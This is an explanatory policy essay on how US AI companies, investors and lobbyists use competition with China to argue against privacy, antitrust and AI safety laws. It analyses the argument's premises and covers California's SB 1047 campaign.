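# How Frontier AI Developers Use Competition with China to Argue Against Regulation

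## Who makes the argument, against which laws, and where it came from

American technology companies have opposed proposed laws for years by pointing to China. In AI policy, this objection has taken a fairly fixed form, the competition argument: lawmakers should reject or weaken a rule on AI because it would make the United States lose its lead over China. The lead is the gap between the best US and Chinese models, usually given in months. The argument is part of a wider story, the race narrative, in which the two countries are in one contest over AI that one of them will win. A person can accept the race narrative and still want strict rules. The Biden administration did roughly that in 2022, when it cut off China's access to advanced chips.

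### The parties

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They do not share one position on China. Meta has financed the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that runs advertisements against AI regulation. According to *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a Responsible Statecraft opinion piece hostile to the industry, it has spent more than $85 million on the effort. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warns that China could overtake the United States, but he uses the warning to argue for tighter limits on chip sales.

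Investors also have a stake, and the most active is Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. Trade groups lobby for their members, so a company can oppose a bill without signing the objection itself. Members of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, and the Information Technology Industry Council represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The US Chamber of Commerce lobbies for business in general.

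Chip makers want something different. Nvidia sells the processors developers use to train their models, and China is one of its markets. The company has called limits on sales to China "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

State legislatures write most of the disputed bills, Congress can override state laws, and the White House sets policy through executive orders and federal agencies. The second Trump administration gave several AI posts to people from the industry. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon.

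### Terms of US law and lobbying

State safety bills would require developers of the most capable AI models to take safety measures, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Developers fight these bills hard partly because they sell the same model everywhere, so a rule in California, where many of them have their headquarters, can change what they do in every other state.

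Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. How much it overrides depends on how the federal law is worded. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and lets states keep stricter laws, while broader preemption overrides those laws too, even if the federal rule that replaces them is weak. In 2025, supporters of preemption in Congress proposed a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

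Companies often defend preemption with the patchwork argument, that complying with many different state laws costs more than complying with one national rule. This argument does not depend on China, since conflicting rules raise a firm's costs whether or not it has a foreign rival. In practice, lobbyists combine it with the argument about competition with China. The head of the American Edge Project warned that "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead. A single national rule as strict as California's would remove the patchwork but would not address the concern about China.

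Export controls are government limits on selling advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools or model weights abroad. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) Chip controls mainly burden the companies that make and sell chips, which helps explain why a frontier developer can support them while Nvidia objects.

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that raised over $100 million. Super PACs are US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, including on advertisements for or against candidates, and may raise unlimited sums to do so, but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future's organizers promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has launched two more super PACs, one for California and one for state races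 elsewhere.

### China's 2017 plan and the American reaction

The race narrative took hold in Washington after July 20, 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) put the plan into English within two weeks. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also called for the core AI industry to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and over 1 trillion by 2030.

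American readers focused on the 2030 goal, but the same text describes China as lacking major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and as having far too few leading researchers. Alongside its plans for growth, it called for China to have its first AI laws, ethical norms and means of assessing AI security by 2025.

The translators published their own readings the same day, and differed somewhat. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa, "not a moonshot", because it had dozens of aims and little on how to reach them beyond spending. He thought it was a mistake to see it merely as a bid for world domination when Chinese officials were chiefly worried about problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an aging country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster expected private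 companies to drive progress more than government planners, and doubted that one nation could lead in AI as a whole. Elsa Kania took the ambition more seriously. She pointed to the plan's detailed agenda, funding and military uses, and judged that China might surpass the United States.

Washington adopted the alarming interpretation. Transformer traces the American fear of losing an AI race to that year, and cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the country as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Booz Allen, a defense contractor, stood to gain if the government agreed.

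Sam Altman of OpenAI was making a similar case in private. In 2017, according to *New Yorker* reporting described by Transformer, he told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace; no rule on AI was at issue. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one official's judgment, and a secret project would not have appeared in a published plan, so it is unclear from this episode whether Altman believed the claim.

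### Privacy and antitrust, 2018 to 2022

The following year, Mark Zuckerberg used the same rivalry to argue against regulation. On April 10, 2018, he testified before two Senate committees about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which changes in the law would help and which would not. According to the U.S. Senate record of the hearing, Zuckerberg named three principles: companies should explain simply what they do with data, users should have complete control over what they share, and the law should leave room for innovation. As an example of the third, he said companies should obtain special consent for face recognition, but Americans still had to be able to innovate there "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

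Zuckerberg's claim was milder than later summaries suggest. He accepted a consent rule and asked that it not go too far. A few minutes later he told Senator Maria Cantwell that Facebook would apply Europe's new privacy controls around the world, including special consent for face recognition, whatever Congress decided. This suggests he did not think a consent requirement alone would give China the lead.

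The factual basis was also weak. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* noted that China already had three billion-dollar companies devoted to face recognition, while the United States had none. Quartz attributed the difference largely to the Chinese state, which backed the technology and used it for public surveillance. American firms were already behind in that market before Congress had passed any consent rule.

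At the same hearing, Zuckerberg also cited China to defend the size of his company. Senator Dan Sullivan asked whether Facebook was too powerful. In the transcript from Sullivan's office, *Senator Sullivan* (2018), Zuckerberg replied that most of its users lived abroad, that Americans should be proud of this, and that Chinese internet companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". His prepared notes, photographed by the Associated Press, were blunter: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Sullivan also raised the concern that regulation might lock in the dominant firms and keep out the next Facebook, and Zuckerberg agreed that lawmakers had to guard against this.

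The antitrust version of the argument soon spread beyond Facebook's founder, as the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, described in a 2023 essay. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, answered calls to split up the company by saying that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". In September 2021, with several antitrust bills before Congress, CCIA argued in a white paper that the bills endangered national security. It objected that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not foreign rivals, and that requiring companies to share data and connect with other services could benefit foreign firms. It also warned of weaker cybersecurity and less help for American police.

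Twelve former senior security officials then wrote a letter with similar wording. *Politico* later found that all twelve had ties to organizations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to. Those ties mean that the letter repeated the same lobbying campaign to Congress under the names of retired officials, but they do not make its reasoning wrong.

President Biden had already rejected this reasoning in his July 2021 executive order on competition, which declared that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization" but more competition at home. Chinese regulators were then taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's largest technology companies, which also made Sandberg's contrast look weaker. Her statement remained literally true, because the authorities fined the companies and did not split them up. Some scholars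 also read the crackdown as the state bringing private firms back into line with its own plans, which is not the motive of an American competition regulator.

In September 2022 a vice president of the Chamber of Commerce objected that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have been the country's first general privacy law, could hurt companies at a time when the United States was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". Proponents of this view tended to picture Chinese firms as free to use personal data as they liked. The AI Now Institute points out that China had by then adopted data protection laws, but concedes that they may be poorly enforced and that the Chinese state surveils its citizens heavily.

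### From the national security commission to safety rules, 2021 to 2023

While companies were citing competition with China to oppose privacy and antitrust bills, officials were using it to argue for government action. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In their final report in 2021, the commissioners warned that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade". They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

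Schmidt's commission had many industry members, and its requests for spending suited the industry, but it called the concentration of AI in a few large firms a threat to American competitiveness. It said that those firms drew talent away from startups and government, and that few others could afford the computing power. Six months later, CCIA's lobbyists cited the same rivalry with China to argue the opposite. According to the AI Now Institute, little came of the commission's concern. The shared computing resource for researchers that officials later proposed would probably have rented its machines from the same large companies.

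When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its director continued its work at the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project. Unlike the commission's antitrust critics in industry, the project's staff addressed the regulation of AI itself. In a September 2022 report, they contrasted the United States with the European Union, which was then debating its AI law, and recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" without making clear what those were.

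In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *Wired* traced the groundwork to a small circle of officials, several of whom had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. One was Jason Matheny, who had also served on Schmidt's commission and had earlier studied existential risk, the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse, at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded the think tank. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses the connection.) These officials saw the race with China as a reason to regulate. They accepted that American chip companies would lose sales, and they justified one of the heaviest restrictions on the technology trade in years with the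 same narrative Facebook had used to oppose rules.

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and policymakers in Washington began to debate regulating general-purpose AI models. In a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. Supporters of safety rules usually started from the harm an AI system might do, through misuse or loss of control, and asked which precautions were worth the drawbacks. Andreessen ranked losing to China above all such dangers, so by his reasoning a precaution that slowed American companies was itself dangerous.

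The shift from privacy and antitrust to safety partly reflects which laws had been proposed. Transformer describes California's SB 1047, which came in 2024, as the first US proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release. Nobody could have lobbied against such a bill in 2018. But people were already using the China argument against consent requirements and merger limits before anyone had drafted a safety rule. Those measures have little in common with a test for dangerous capabilities, so the claim that safety testing would make the US lose its lead needs evidence about safety testing.

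Andreessen has said that policymakers he talks to in Washington often start out in favor of regulating AI, but switch to "we need to beat the Chinese" when he brings up China. In 2024 his firm paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators about SB 1047, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

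## The competition argument and the claims it depends on

The slogan on that 2024 website, that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", gives the conclusion of the competition argument without the reasoning. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Leadership in AI brings a large and lasting advantage.
2. China is close enough to the United States to take that leadership.
3. The proposed rule would slow American developers by an amount that matters.
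4. The rule would not slow Chinese developers equally.
5. Losing the lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent.

Therefore, lawmakers should reject the rule.

Premises 1 and 2, that AI leadership matters and that China is close, stay the same whichever rule is under debate. The other three concern a particular rule, so a speaker has to defend them again for each bill. Someone who shows only the first two could also use them against a corporate tax.

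In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, identifies three assumptions behind what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice": that a burst of speed can become a durable lead, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than lightly governed AI takes away. These match premises 1, 3 and 5. He does not list the premises that China is close behind and that regulation slows Chinese developers less, but the argument fails without them. If China were ten years behind, the United States could accept a delay, and if a rule slowed both countries equally, the gap would stay the same. Abiri also attributes to the doctrine a claim that many of its defenders would reject, that every extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. The five premises don't require this claim, since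 a person can accept them all about one bill and still support another.

Premise 5 compares two harms, but a rule usually only changes how likely each one is. A fair comparison weighs the harm of losing the lead, multiplied by how much the rule raises its chance, against the harm the rule targets, multiplied by how much the rule lowers its chance. Suppose, for illustration, that losing the lead would be ten times as bad as the disaster a safety test guards against. If the test raised the chance of losing the lead by one percentage point, it would have to cut the chance of the disaster by more than ten points to be worth having. If it raised the chance by a hundredth of a point, a cut of more than a tenth of a point would be enough. Showing that losing to China would be terrible therefore does not settle whether a given rule is a mistake.

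The effect on the lead also depends on whether a rule delays releases or slows research. If a test delays every model's release by two weeks while the developer keeps working on the next one, the lead shrinks by two weeks in total. If a rule makes all of a developer's research 4% slower, the lead shrinks by about two weeks every year.

The first two premises are also in tension. If China can catch up quickly, leads in AI do not seem to last, and there is less reason to give up a safety rule to keep one. Defenders can answer that today's leads are short but a later one might last because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system good enough at AI research improves itself and the country that has it first pulls away. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) treat this as a potential case for a durable lead but doubt that it would produce one, because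 they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity.

Some officials define winning in terms of market share. David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar, defined it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer. Releasing a model a few weeks late would probably matter less in a competition for customers than in a race to build self-improving AI.

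### What the slogans leave out

People who make the argument in public seldom give all five premises. The shortest version, according to the physicist Max Tegmark, is "But China!" He told the host of NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* that it was by far the easiest way for American companies to avoid regulation. Longer slogans usually contain one premise. Arbel and Tokson collected most of the slogans in the table, and Transformer quotes the remark by Sacks.

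| Slogan | Speaker | Premise stated | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere" | Senator Chuck Schumer | Leadership brings a large advantage (1) | Whether any rule would make America fall behind |
| "we can't let China get the upper hand" | Advertisements for the 2025 moratorium | Losing the lead would be bad (1, by implication) | How state laws would give China the upper hand |
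| "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" | Senator Ted Cruz | Rules slow American developers (3) | Which rules, by how much, and what they would prevent |
| "A fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" | A technology lobbyist | State laws slow American developers (3) | Whether one strict national law would slow them less |
| Biden's AI order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" | David Sacks | The rule binds one side only (4) | How much the order slowed anyone |
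| "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Losing is worse than the harm (5) | How much time a given precaution would take |

Hegseth's sentence is the plainest statement of premise 5, though he was ordering the military to adopt AI, not opposing a bill. Speakers tend to cite the news to show that China is close to the US in AI. Neil Bradley (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that China was "already showing signs of taking the lead" when he asked Congress for a national "learning period" on AI.

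The fuller statements also have gaps. In its letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was therefore the worst time for new burdens. The firm then detailed the bill's costs, objecting to certifications under penalty of perjury, outside audits, and a requirement that developers build in a way to shut down their models. It also addressed premise 5, arguing that the bill's benefits to California were "essentially nil" because federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. The firm never said whether Chinese developers would have to comply.

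OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener nineteen days later and mentioned China only once, saying that a federal framework would help America keep its advantage over China. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to state officials overseeing safety protocols for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But OpenAI didn't name any duty in the bill that would delay a model, so it asserted premise 3 without arguing for it.

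OpenAI set out the argument most fully in March 2025, when its vice president Chris Lehane (2025) sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. He wrote that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and that state laws were easier to enforce against domestic companies than Chinese ones. He was more cautious on premise 3, writing that the laws "could" impose burdens that "may" hinder competitiveness. He argued for overriding the laws without discussing what harms they might prevent.

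### Four different conclusions

People who accept the same premises make different requests. In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, David Meyer (2025) noticed this when he compared the companies' proposals for the White House plan. The differences matter because the premises support some requests better than others.

The most sweeping conclusion is that there should be no rules. In his 2023 essay calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, Marc Andreessen proposed that companies of all sizes build AI aggressively without government interference, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*. That conclusion requires premises 3, 4 and 5 to be true of every possible rule. Andreessen feared Chinese dominance because he believed China sees AI as a tool of authoritarian control and plans to spread that use around the world (quoted and summarized in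 Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). This supports the claim that losing would be bad, but not any claim about what a particular rule would cost.

Supporters of the 2025 moratorium drew a narrower conclusion, that states should make no rules, and some of them promised that Congress would write national rules later. Researchers at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics objected in *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating* that Congress was offering no federal law to replace the state ones. Until Congress passes one, blocking state rules leaves no AI-specific rules on matters that only the states have addressed. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who favors preemption, acknowledged this possibility in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), writing that Congress could set standards for frontier models or simply stop the states from doing so.

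OpenAI's 2024 letter asked for a federal rule instead. This conclusion fits the competition argument worst, because a federal safety test as strict as California's would slow American developers just as much and would not bind Chinese ones any better. A company therefore needs another reason to prefer the federal rule. OpenAI's was that federal agencies have the expertise and intelligence to handle weapons risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. That may be true, but it doesn't depend on competition with China.

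The last conclusion is that government should help the industry, with money or by exempting it from existing law. Lehane asked for liability protections and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material, which The Washington Times (2025) reported he called "a matter of national security". He argued that Chinese developers probably already have the same data and will ignore copyright, so enforcing it handicaps American companies and does little for authors. He also proposed exempting companies that volunteer for federal review of their models from state rules on model security. In an interview published by Insurance Journal (2025), he said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". To justify requests like these, a company has to show that the help would extend the American lead and that this is worth more than what authors or injured people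 give up. Showing that a new rule is harmful does not establish either point.

### Arguments that resemble it

The competition argument is most closely related to the objection to a patchwork of state AI laws. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation combined the two in *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), a statement from ITIF, the technology think tank that houses his center. He argued that America was in a global race with countries like China, so it should not "shackle its AI companies" with a patchwork. The two objections are separate, though, because one strict national law would end the patchwork but not the worry about China.

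Companies also say that they or their engineers will leave the state. Andreessen Horowitz listed China among the places California might lose developers to, but all its examples of relocation were within the United States. Apple, HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters or built major sites in Texas or North Carolina. Those moves took jobs from California, but they don't help China, because a model trained in Austin is still American. The firm also wrote that developers could escape the bill by moving out of state, which makes the bill less of a threat to the national lead. Its other evidence was that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from Europe, which doesn't show that companies would move their development.

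The argument that careful developers should stay ahead starts from similar premises but treats safety as the goal. Abiri recounts that in 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries who did not share American values. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Transformer reports that he credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a policy research institute. Someone who reasons this way can oppose a general pause and still support safety rules. The lead is valuable partly because it gives careful developers time to take precautions, so a rule that makes them use some of that time to do so is not obviously a loss. The argument depends on the leading companies being careful, however, and Abiri thinks framing AI as a race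 to manage risks before adversaries exploit them encourages acceleration anyway.

### Hard cases

**A rule can bind anyone who sells in California.** If a Chinese company must pass the same test to sell there, premise 4 is false as the law is written. But OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that Chinese companies "aren't likely to abide by US state laws". This is plausible for a developer like DeepSeek, which gives its models away, because California would have trouble stopping a free download. It is less plausible for a company with paying customers in the state. A Chinese developer could also skip California and lose one market, while an American company has more to lose by giving up customers at home. Dropping the rule is one response to these problems, but they are also reasons to enforce it better against foreign sellers, or to keep those that do not comply out of the market.

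A duty to publish a safety plan would take some staff time at a developer that already writes one, but it would not lengthen training. In the same letter, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, as OpenAI had. If a company is willing to meet one set of safety commitments, a state duty to do the same would add little beyond paperwork. Andreessen Horowitz raised a different worry about SB 1047, that competitors or "bad actors" could use public records requests to get confidential material from safety reports. On this theory, disclosure speeds up rivals without slowing the leader. Lawmakers could address this by letting developers withhold sensitive passages, so the objection applies only to one detail of a publication duty.

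**A duty to protect model weights from theft.** Andreessen Horowitz listed SB 1047's cybersecurity requirements among its burdens, and they probably were one, especially for a small company. But anyone who believes that the lead matters and that China is close should care a great deal about theft, because stolen weights can give a rival in a day what took months to build. Lehane's own submission proposed security requirements to keep China from stealing model weights from American data centers abroad. A security rule should be judged by its net effect on the lead. If it delays a developer by one month but prevents a theft that would have cut the lead by six, it protects the lead. It also matters whether the rule works. Andreessen Horowitz argued that hackers could exploit the shutdown mechanism SB 1047 required. If so, concern for the lead would count against that mechanism and in favor of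 the security duty.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require companies to file details of their algorithms and undergo security assessments. If the United States adopted similar requirements and China enforced its own, premise 4 would fail. Defenders of the competition argument can reply that China's version is looser in practice. Abiri notes that regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules, and cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage.

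Others have objected to such rules because China has them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, who cautioned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place" at a Senate hearing in the 2023–2024 series. Gupta was concerned that a state-driven approach would harm the public, not that it would slow AI development. But if lawmakers accepted both this objection and the argument that rules China lacks would put the US at a disadvantage, they would have grounds to reject any rule.

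Chinese officials make their own version of the competition argument. In 2018 Xi Jinping called on the country to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and at the United Nations in 2023 the Chinese ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. Abiri interprets the softening of the 2023 rules partly as a response to this competition, but stresses that China kept its content and security controls. A Chinese company could tell its government that a safety rule would let America win, and premises 1 to 4 of its argument would be about as good as the American ones. If both governments accepted the argument and dropped rules that slowed their companies equally, each country would lose its protections and the gap between them would stay the same, a result Abiri calls mutually assured deregulation.

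Each government may still be right that acting alone would hurt it, but the argument treats the rival's behavior as fixed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin sums up this belief, which he rejects, as "if we slow down, China won't." But the rival reacts to what the other side says. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that the American plan's talk of a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also raises the possibility that the race narrative could push China into a race it is not now running. Whether the two countries could agree to slow down together is a separate question.

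A European company could make the same argument about falling behind the United States, but it would have trouble with premise 5. Americans who make the argument say that Chinese leadership in AI would spread authoritarian rule, and a European company can hardly claim the same about the United States. It would have to rely on lost sales and dependence on foreign suppliers. These are real harms, but a serious safety benefit could outweigh them much more easily.

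### The strongest version

The strongest version of the argument is more modest than the slogans and does not deny that AI is dangerous. The Stanford Review essay *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* accepts that AI systems have been linked to suicides and cyberattacks and could cause an existential crisis "if mismanaged", and it opposes only state regulation. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who testified before a House committee, proposed a temporary moratorium on "excessive" AI regulation so that the industry could develop without heavy early rules, as personal computers and the internet had.

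Four arguments can be combined to support that request. First, small burdens add up. A single reporting duty may cost little, but Lehane counted 781 state AI bills in early 2025, and a developer cannot know which ones will pass. Second, the burden grows without any new vote because developers keep using more computing power to train models. Andreessen Horowitz expected the number of models above SB 1047's threshold to at least triple within a year. Third, rules on development can slow research that never leads to a product, whereas most technology regulation applies once a product reaches customers. Fourth, Congress can pass a safety law in three years if one proves necessary, but if AI systems begin to improve themselves, a country that has fallen behind may never catch up.

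The argument depends mostly on its point about timing, which is a good reason to delay a rule whose benefits can wait. That point is weaker against rules aimed at harms that are also irreversible, such as a released model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Both regulating and waiting then risk something that nobody can undo, so lawmakers still have to compare probabilities. The number of bills is not decisive either. Most bills never become law (about 11% did in 2025, according to the Stanford Review), and the combined burden of hundreds of bills is not a reason to reject one that adds little to it. Waiting also makes rules harder to pass, since an industry that has grown up without them will have more money to fight them.

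### Murphy's reply

The best-known reply from Congress is that regulation helps a country win. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, made this argument in a Substack essay in June 2025, after visiting Silicon Valley that March. An aide told Axios that companies and investors there had told Murphy that everything was worth it to win against China. Murphy wrote that the industry's argument "feels correct on its face" and agreed that America should want the jobs and power that come with dominating AI. He said he too wanted to reach advanced AI before China, but "not at any cost".

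In quotations released by his office, Senator Chris Murphy rejected premise 4 because China had begun building its own system of AI rules between 2021 and 2023. He rejected premise 3 because a Chinese company had produced DeepSeek's advanced model under that system, which in his view proved that regulation and innovation "can, and do, co-exist". He also wrote that without rules, mass unemployment and the erosion of its values would leave America to "rot from the inside out" and give China "a free lane to pass us".

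The DeepSeek example is weaker evidence than Murphy claimed. It shows that a company can build a strong model under Chinese rules, but premise 3 is about speed, and the example doesn't show how much sooner the company would have built the model without those rules. The Chinese rules also focus heavily on political content, so it is unclear whether they resemble the American proposals. Murphy called the industry's argument a "fraud" and said companies cared only about profit, but the premises could be true even if he is right about the companies' motives.

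His point about self-inflicted damage is more original because he measures the race by national strength, including jobs and public trust, while the usual argument measures it by the quality of the best models. By his measure, a country could reach AGI first and still end up behind. But his point supports only the rules that would prevent the damage he describes. His main concern was job losses, and a law requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities would do little to prevent them. His essay is therefore a better argument for labor and consumer protection than for the state safety bills.

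Arbel and Tokson make a version of this argument that applies more directly to safety rules. They suggest that America should aim to lead in AI that is reliable and safe as well as capable, since users also care about cost, speed and reliability and do not all pick the "smartest" system. This fits Sacks's idea of winning, in which the world adopts American technology, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the race ends with the first self-improving system. Even in a contest for customers, a safety rule helps American companies only if buyers can tell which models are safer and care enough to choose them.

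## The campaigns against state safety bills in California and New York

SB 1047 angered technology companies and investors more than any of the dozens of other AI bills California lawmakers proposed in 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it that February. Over the next seven months, developers, investors and trade groups sent the legislature and the governor many letters opposing it, which show how much of their case rested on China.

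### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047 covered AI models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill also covered versions that another company had spent $10 million or more modifying, and it applied to any company doing business in California.

The bill would have required developers of these models to test whether a model could help someone attack public infrastructure, launch a damaging cyberattack, or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Developers would also have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft, outside audits and a way to shut the model down. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the bill would have barred them from releasing a model that still carried an "unreasonable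 risk" of someone using a hazardous capability. Companies would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm from models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The version that Andreessen Horowitz analyzed in early August allowed penalties of 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

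Wiener thought his bill asked for little that was new. The leading developers had already promised the White House they would take safety measures, and he said the bill would turn those promises into law.

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. In August, Assembly members dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, leaving a Board of Frontier Models in its place, and changed a clause that would have exposed executives to perjury charges. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that the Assembly then passed the bill 49 to 15.

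### What the opponents wrote

The opponents' most specific objection concerned open models, whose weights a developer publishes for anyone to download and change. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, raised it in an August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that developers cannot control what others do with a model once it is published. If the law made them responsible for harm from altered copies, their safest course would be to stop publishing, and startups would lose the free models they build on. She added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off.

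Opponents and reporters disagreed about which models the bill would make developers responsible for. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the liability and shutdown duty applied only to models that developers directly control, which would exclude most downloaded copies. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) maintained in September that a developer would be liable for any model that someone built from the developer's own model.

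People had downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than 300 million times, so the company had an obvious interest in this question. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained to Wiener in June of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a duty to meet standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI. The passages The Markup and the Washington Examiner quoted from the two companies are about open models and California's economy, and none mentions China.

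Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, organized a letter that more than 130 founders signed. The founders warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". Under the clause they had in mind, executives risked a perjury charge only if they lied to the state about a model's design or testing.

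Andreessen Horowitz made the China claim most bluntly on stopsb1047.com, the website it paid for, which also gave visitors a form letter to send to their representatives. The firm was more careful in its own letter to Wiener. Its seven summary points were that the bill was too vague, would reach startups, threaten criminal penalties, create new civil liability, hurt California's economy, burden models with a shutdown requirement, and favor closed models over open ones. None of these points is about China. The letter's introduction said that Chinese companies were catching up, citing a single *New York Times* article published a week earlier. The letter gave much more space to legal objections, including a claim that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states.

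Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and a cofounder of the AI company Databricks, gave a better explanation than the website of how the bill might help China. He predicted that if it passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. He identified a duty, liability for published models, and a way for Chinese developers to gain from it. But three of the top six open models were already Chinese before any such law existed, according to an evaluation method Stoica helped devise, so Chinese developers had other sources of strength. His prediction could also have come true while closed American models kept their lead.

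Most trade groups left China out of their arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) worried about small businesses, which use open models to compete with larger firms, and about a patchwork of state rules. In a joint letter with seven other groups, NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, called the harms the bill aimed to prevent "entirely theoretical" but the compliance costs real. For a foreign example, these groups pointed to Europe. An EU official had described the bill as essential to aligning California's AI policy with Europe's, and the groups took this as a warning because they blamed European rules for Europe's weak technology sector.

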